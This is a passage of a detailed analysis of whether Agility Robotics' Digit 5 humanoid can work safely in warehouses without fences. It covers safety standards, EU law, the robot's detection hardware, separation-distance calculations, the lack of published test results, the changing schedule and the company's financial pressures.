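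They propose that ASTM should lead on test methods, IEEE on performance metrics and ISO on safety thresholds. For example, ASTM might specify how hard and where to push a robot, IEEE might define a score for its recovery, and ISO might set the score it has to reach. The three bodies would need to work closely together, because a threshold is useless without an agreed way to measure whether a robot meets it. The division is already less tidy in practice, since ISO has its own final draft on test methods for the locomotion of legged service robots.

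They write that extending current safety requirements will not be enough for humanoids, but for warehouse work they recommend extending ISO 10218 and its companion on collaborative robots. They consider most warehouse risks manageable under existing standards, though they want more guidance for handoffs and crowded aisles, including guidance on stability. Digit would meet these situations outside its workcell. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* also lists dynamic stability among the risks that existing standards overlook.

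Research may not fill the gap quickly. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies and found that most concerned physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards.

### What the law requires

Compliance with ISO and ANSI standards is voluntary. In the United States, the General Duty Clause binds the employer that uses the robot, whether or not a standard exists. A warehouse operator does not have to wait for ISO 25785-1 before removing a fence, but it could hardly argue that falls are an unknown hazard when the manufacturer has written about them. Agility Robotics mentions bipartisan efforts in Congress towards regulation similar to Europe's.

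European law puts more of the burden on the manufacturer. The EU Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, with no transition period, according to NSAI. Under the regulation, a failed connection to a remote control must not create a dangerous situation. The earlier Digit with an external controller would probably have broken this rule. Autonomous mobile machines must travel safely within a defined area, using either physical borders or obstacle detection, so the regulation does not require a fence.

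Manufacturers can usually assess their own machines under the regulation, but an outside assessor, known as a notified body, must validate safety systems that have "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning. It is less clear whether this requirement covers a network that Agility trains before delivery and then leaves unchanged. If it doesn't, Agility may be able to sell Digit 5 in Europe without an outside check of the robot's human detection.

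If a machine follows a harmonised standard, which is one the EU has formally accepted as matching the law, its manufacturer can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies began a project in January 2026 to adopt ISO 25785-1, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. EU acceptance may take longer than publication, however. NSAI reports that 198 of 243 assessments of proposed harmonised standards in the year to March 2025 found non-compliance. Until the EU accepts a standard for balancing robots, Agility will have to justify its protection against falls through its own risk assessment.

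## Can Digit 5 work safely without a fence?

Digit 5 might be able to work safely without a fence in places where it can see people from several metres away. But Agility does not appear to have published test results showing how reliably the robot detects people or how often it falls.

### How Digit 5 reacts to people

Unlike Digit 4, Digit 5 can detect people nearby, using new sensors and AI models that search their data. When the models detect someone, the separate safety controller can override what the robot is doing. Depending on the situation, the robot then avoids the person, stops or sits down, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). It also uses lights and sounds to warn people before it moves.

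Hurst says Digit 5 handles safety decisions onboard. Agility's cloud software, Arc, coordinates the fleet's work, but the safety system can intervene without a connection to Arc. This design avoids the fault in the earlier Digit, which fell when it lost contact with its external controller.

The controller still depends on the AI models, and if they miss someone, the robot walks on.

Sitting is a safer way to end an encounter than standing still, because a stably seated robot can lose power without falling and has less far to fall if something knocks it over. If sitting lowers Digit 5's centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.4 metres, the energy of a fall drops from about 1,140 joules to about 510. But sitting down probably takes longer than stopping, and it works only while the robot still controls its legs.

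The safety equipment is expensive. 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026), a Chinese analysis of Agility's merger filing and its October investor day, puts the parts for one Digit 5 at about $150,000, up from $125,000 for Digit 4. It attributes the increase to additional sensors and safety computers. These also make the robot larger and heavier, which makes a fall somewhat worse, although stronger legs probably account for most of the extra 64 kg.

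### What NVIDIA and FORT Robotics add

Digit 5's human detection runs on IGX Thor, an industrial computer from the chip company NVIDIA. Besides its main AI processor, the computer has a smaller one, which NVIDIA calls a safety island. The island has its own power, clock and connections, so it can keep running if the main processor crashes. NVIDIA says the island can meet safety integrity level 3. For equipment in continuous use, this level's limit on dangerous failures is ten times stricter than the one for Digit 4's safety functions.

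That rating covers faults in the electronics and mistakes in how engineers developed them, but not a neural network's failure to recognise a person. The chip's more than 22,000 built-in safety mechanisms don't cover that failure either.

Halos is NVIDIA's safety software for robots. Its core is an operating system, and one version runs the safety functions in a separate compartment from the AI software, so a crash in one doesn't necessarily affect the other.

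NVIDIA also offers Halos software for cameras mounted around a building, which it calls "outside-in" safety. The cameras track people and vehicles, while another program checks whether the images have become unreliable, for instance because a light has failed. In NVIDIA's main example, a driverless forklift loads a trailer, and its onboard sensors repeatedly detect the trailer's walls as obstacles. The system mutes the forklift's onboard safety functions while the loading area is empty and restores them when a worker steps in. TÜV Rheinland inspected the safety concept.

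Cameras mounted in the building could spot a person around a corner and give Digit time to sit. But if a site also used them to suspend Digit's own detection of people in an aisle that looked empty, anyone the cameras missed would have no protection. Hurst has said that safety decisions stay on the robot, which suggests that Agility does not plan to do this.

FORT Robotics, a supplier of wireless safety controls, is working with Agility on a similar site-wide layer. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a pendant that lets a manager stop a robot and systems that extend Digit's awareness beyond its own sensors. According to FORT Robotics' *FORT Wireless E-Stop Pro*, the company sells a wearable emergency stop whose commands have a level 3 certification, though Digit may use a different model.

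Digit 4 already came with a pendant, which is little help when a worker walks round a corner into a robot's path. The site-wide layer could help more, particularly with hundreds of robots, but neither company seems to have said which sites will have it or whether Digit 5 needs it to work without barriers.

### How much room does the robot need?

Agility Robotics says that its new robot will share a space with people "at a safe distance", without giving the distance. The industrial robot standards have a formula for it. ISO published the formula in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, its specification on collaborative robots, and brought it into ISO 10218 with the 2025 revision:

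S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S is the protective separation distance, the gap at which the robot must start reacting. S_h is how far the person walks before the robot has stopped. S_r is how far the robot travels before it reacts, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C allows for how far a person can reach into the monitored area before the sensors detect it, and the two Z terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

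Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the usual assumption in safety standards, and the robot walks towards the person at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and then slows evenly to a stop over 1 second. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Agility.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person walking (S_h) | 1.6 × (0.2 + 1.0) | 1.92 m |
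| Robot before it reacts (S_r) | 1.0 × 0.2 | 0.20 m |
| Robot braking (S_s) | ½ × 1.0 × 1.0 | 0.50 m |
| Total before C and Z | | 2.62 m |

The person's walking makes up almost three quarters of the total, so the time the robot takes matters more than the distance it covers.

The formula allows a person to reach the robot as soon as it stops, but a Digit is harmless only once it is sitting. If stopping and sitting down take 3 seconds together, the person walks 5.12 metres in the meantime and the total rises to 5.82 metres. Every extra second adds 1.6 metres.

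If the robot stops after 1 second but topples towards the person instead of sitting, its body covers about 1.8 metres of floor, so the required distance grows from 2.62 to 4.42 metres. With its arms stretched above its head, Digit 5 reaches about 2.2 metres, which would raise the distance to 4.82 metres. If the fall takes a second and the person keeps walking, the distance grows by another 1.6 metres, to about 6 metres even with the robot's arms down. Most people would stop or step back when they saw a robot falling, but the formula does not include that reaction.

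Warehouse aisles built for ordinary forklifts are often less than 4 metres wide, so a standing Digit could fall on a person walking past. The robot would have to sit down whenever someone came by. If that happened 200 times a day and took 30 seconds each time, the robot would lose 100 minutes, or about 8% of a 20-hour working day. Many customers could probably accept that, but a busy aisle might have several times as many passers-by.

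Blind corners are worse because someone who appears 1.5 metres away reaches the robot in less than a second if neither reacts. Digit 5 would have to detect them and get down in that time. It could approach corners slowly, avoid them, or rely on cameras in the building. Onboard sensors alone cannot solve this problem, however accurate, because they cannot detect people through shelving.

### Wise's seven problems

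Agility and its partners have said something relevant to each of the seven problems that Wise listed at Automate, but they have mostly described the robot's features and said very little about how well those features work.

| Problem | What is public about Digit 5 | What does not appear to be public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety faults | Separate safety controller; computer that checks its own hardware | Failure rate of the whole safety system |
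| Human-robot interaction | Lights and sounds before it moves | Whether workers notice and understand them |
| Safety zones | Works at "a safe distance" | The distance, and how it changes with speed or load |
| Safety responses | Avoids, stops or sits | How long sitting takes and how often it fails |
| Payload control | Carries up to 22.7 kg; kept hold of a load after a stumble | What it does with a load when it sits |
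| Safe manipulators | Swappable paddle, pincer, claw or five-fingered hand | Limits on force and speed for each tool |
| Human detection | AI models on IGX Thor; new sensors | How often it misses a person or raises a false alarm |

The stumble comes from a test in which Agility suddenly removed the floor under the robot. The robot took a corrective step and held on to its load, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le Digit 5 d'Agility gagne de nouvelles jambes* (2026), a French page of AI-written news summaries. This is the most relevant public evidence about falls, since the robot faced a real disturbance while carrying something. But the manufacturer ran the demonstration, and one successful recovery does not show how many attempts failed or how large a disturbance the robot can recover from.

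A load also makes sitting harder. Digit 5 might drop its load before it sits, as Digit 4 might. In an empty workcell, that would only damage the goods, but in an open aisle a falling 22.7 kg tote could break someone's foot. If the robot held on to the tote, it would have no free hands to steady itself.

Because the tools are swappable, Agility or its customer would need to assess the hands more than once. A flat paddle and a claw can cause different injuries with the same force, so a robot that is safe with one may not be safe with the other.

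### The evidence so far

Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a scene from Agility's promotional material in which Digit 5 drops to its knees when a person turns a corner. The scene shows the robot can do this at least once, in a setting Agility chose. A viewer cannot tell how many takes it needed, how far away the person was, or whether the robot would react the same way to someone carrying a large box in front of their body.

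Agility often cites more than 65,000 hours of operation. Those hours come from earlier Digits working behind barriers that kept people out, so they show that the robots can carry totes day after day, but not how a Digit would react to people. A count of falls during those hours would be informative, but Agility does not seem to have published one. Even a good record would only partly apply to Digit 5, which has redesigned legs and weighs twice as much as Digit 4.

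It is also unclear how much of the time the robots spent moving. Digit has handled a little over 100,000 totes at GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, which would take about 1,500 hours at the 66 totes an hour that Agility showed at Automate. The other sites may have been busier, or the total hours may include a lot of waiting.

Agility has not yet made public any outside check of Digit 5. The field inspection it advertises took place in 2025, before Digit 5 reached its final form. No certification body appears to have announced a certificate for the robot since September 2026, and in November MoveTheNeedle.news still called cooperative safety "a development objective".

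NVIDIA's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab is inspecting Digit's safety software, AI components and protection against cyberattacks. The lab checks whether a customer has correctly built NVIDIA's safety components into its product. If the product passes, the lab issues a certificate, which the customer takes to a certification agency such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions for final approval.

NVIDIA is in an awkward position because it sells Agility the computer and runs the lab that inspects it. *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (O'Brien, 2026) also names NVIDIA among Agility's backers. The lab has outside accreditation, which the head of ANSI said in NVIDIA's announcement confirms its "competence and impartiality", and NVIDIA's engineers probably know better than anyone how its chips can fail. Still, the final agency's judgement will be worth more if it examines the whole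 robot and does not rely too heavily on NVIDIA's work. NVIDIA advertises that customers do not need to have its platform re-evaluated from scratch.

The lab's review, as NVIDIA describes it, also does not cover mechanical stability, so Digit 5 could pass the review and still fall too often.

Le Fil Robotique reports that Agility also plans to seek CE marking, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European law. Manufacturers can usually assess their own machines, so the mark alone would not show that anyone else had tested Digit 5 around people.

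### The changing schedule

| Date of statement | What Agility said or planned |
| --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Demonstration outside the workcell later that year |
| Late 2025 | Full commercial availability in early 2027 |
| Mid-2026 | First units with customers in December 2026 |
| September 2026 | Early access in the first half of 2027, general sale at the end of 2027 |
| October 2026 | Early access in the first half of 2027, general sale at the end of 2027 or in early 2028 |

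Agility does not appear to have given the 2025 demonstration in public. Johnson told McKinsey that cooperative safety was a hard problem, "but we have solved it". The early 2027 date comes from OODA Loop's summary of an interview with her, and the October dates come from 钛媒体's account of the investor day. When Agility's shares began trading in November, Deutscher (2026) still reported general availability in 2027 in *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger*.

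The date for general sale has therefore slipped by most of a year since late 2025. The delay is weak evidence about safety, because a careful company that found and fixed a problem would also be late. It does show that "solved" described work that was still far from a finished product.

Agility plans to use the first customer deployments to validate Digit 5's safety before producing it in larger numbers, Le Fil Robotique reports. This is reasonable if barriers stay up until the safety data has been collected, but removing them on the first day would make workers at those sites part of the test. Agility does not seem to have said whether the barriers will stay up during validation. GXO's next two sites, in North Carolina and Tennessee, will start with Digit 4 in early 2027 and switch to Digit 5 once it is on sale, so they will presumably begin with fences.

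### What Agility stands to gain

Hurst calls cooperative safety "the critical unlock for scaled humanoid adoption", according to The Robot Report. Agility has a lot of money at stake. The merger that took the company public raised about $465 million before expenses, Rojas (2026) reported in *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*. Before the merger, Agility's management and its auditor had warned of substantial doubt that the company could keep operating for another year without that money, according to 钛媒体. The chief financial officer's model assumes $175 million for research, sales and administration in 2026. At that rate, the new money would last less than three years, before counting the cost of building robots.

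The $300 million in orders for Digit 5 is also less certain than it sounds. Koetsier attributed it to customers across manufacturing, warehousing and logistics, but according to 钛媒体, the merger filing describes a single unnamed customer that is a related party, meaning it has ties to Agility beyond the purchase. The deal covers about 1,000 robots over four years, and the customer receives rights to buy Agility shares as the robots go into service. Each new batch depends on Digit 5 being able to do another task at an agreed throughput.

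Agility has reasons to be careful too. It rents out its robots, so it remains involved for years after delivery. It also markets itself on safety, so a serious injury could ruin the company.

But throughput targets conflict with caution. A more sensitive detector misses fewer people but causes more needless stops, so the robot moves fewer totes. Agility would be choosing the sensitivity while its next orders depended on how many totes the robot moved, so customers have good reason to want someone outside the company to check the setting.
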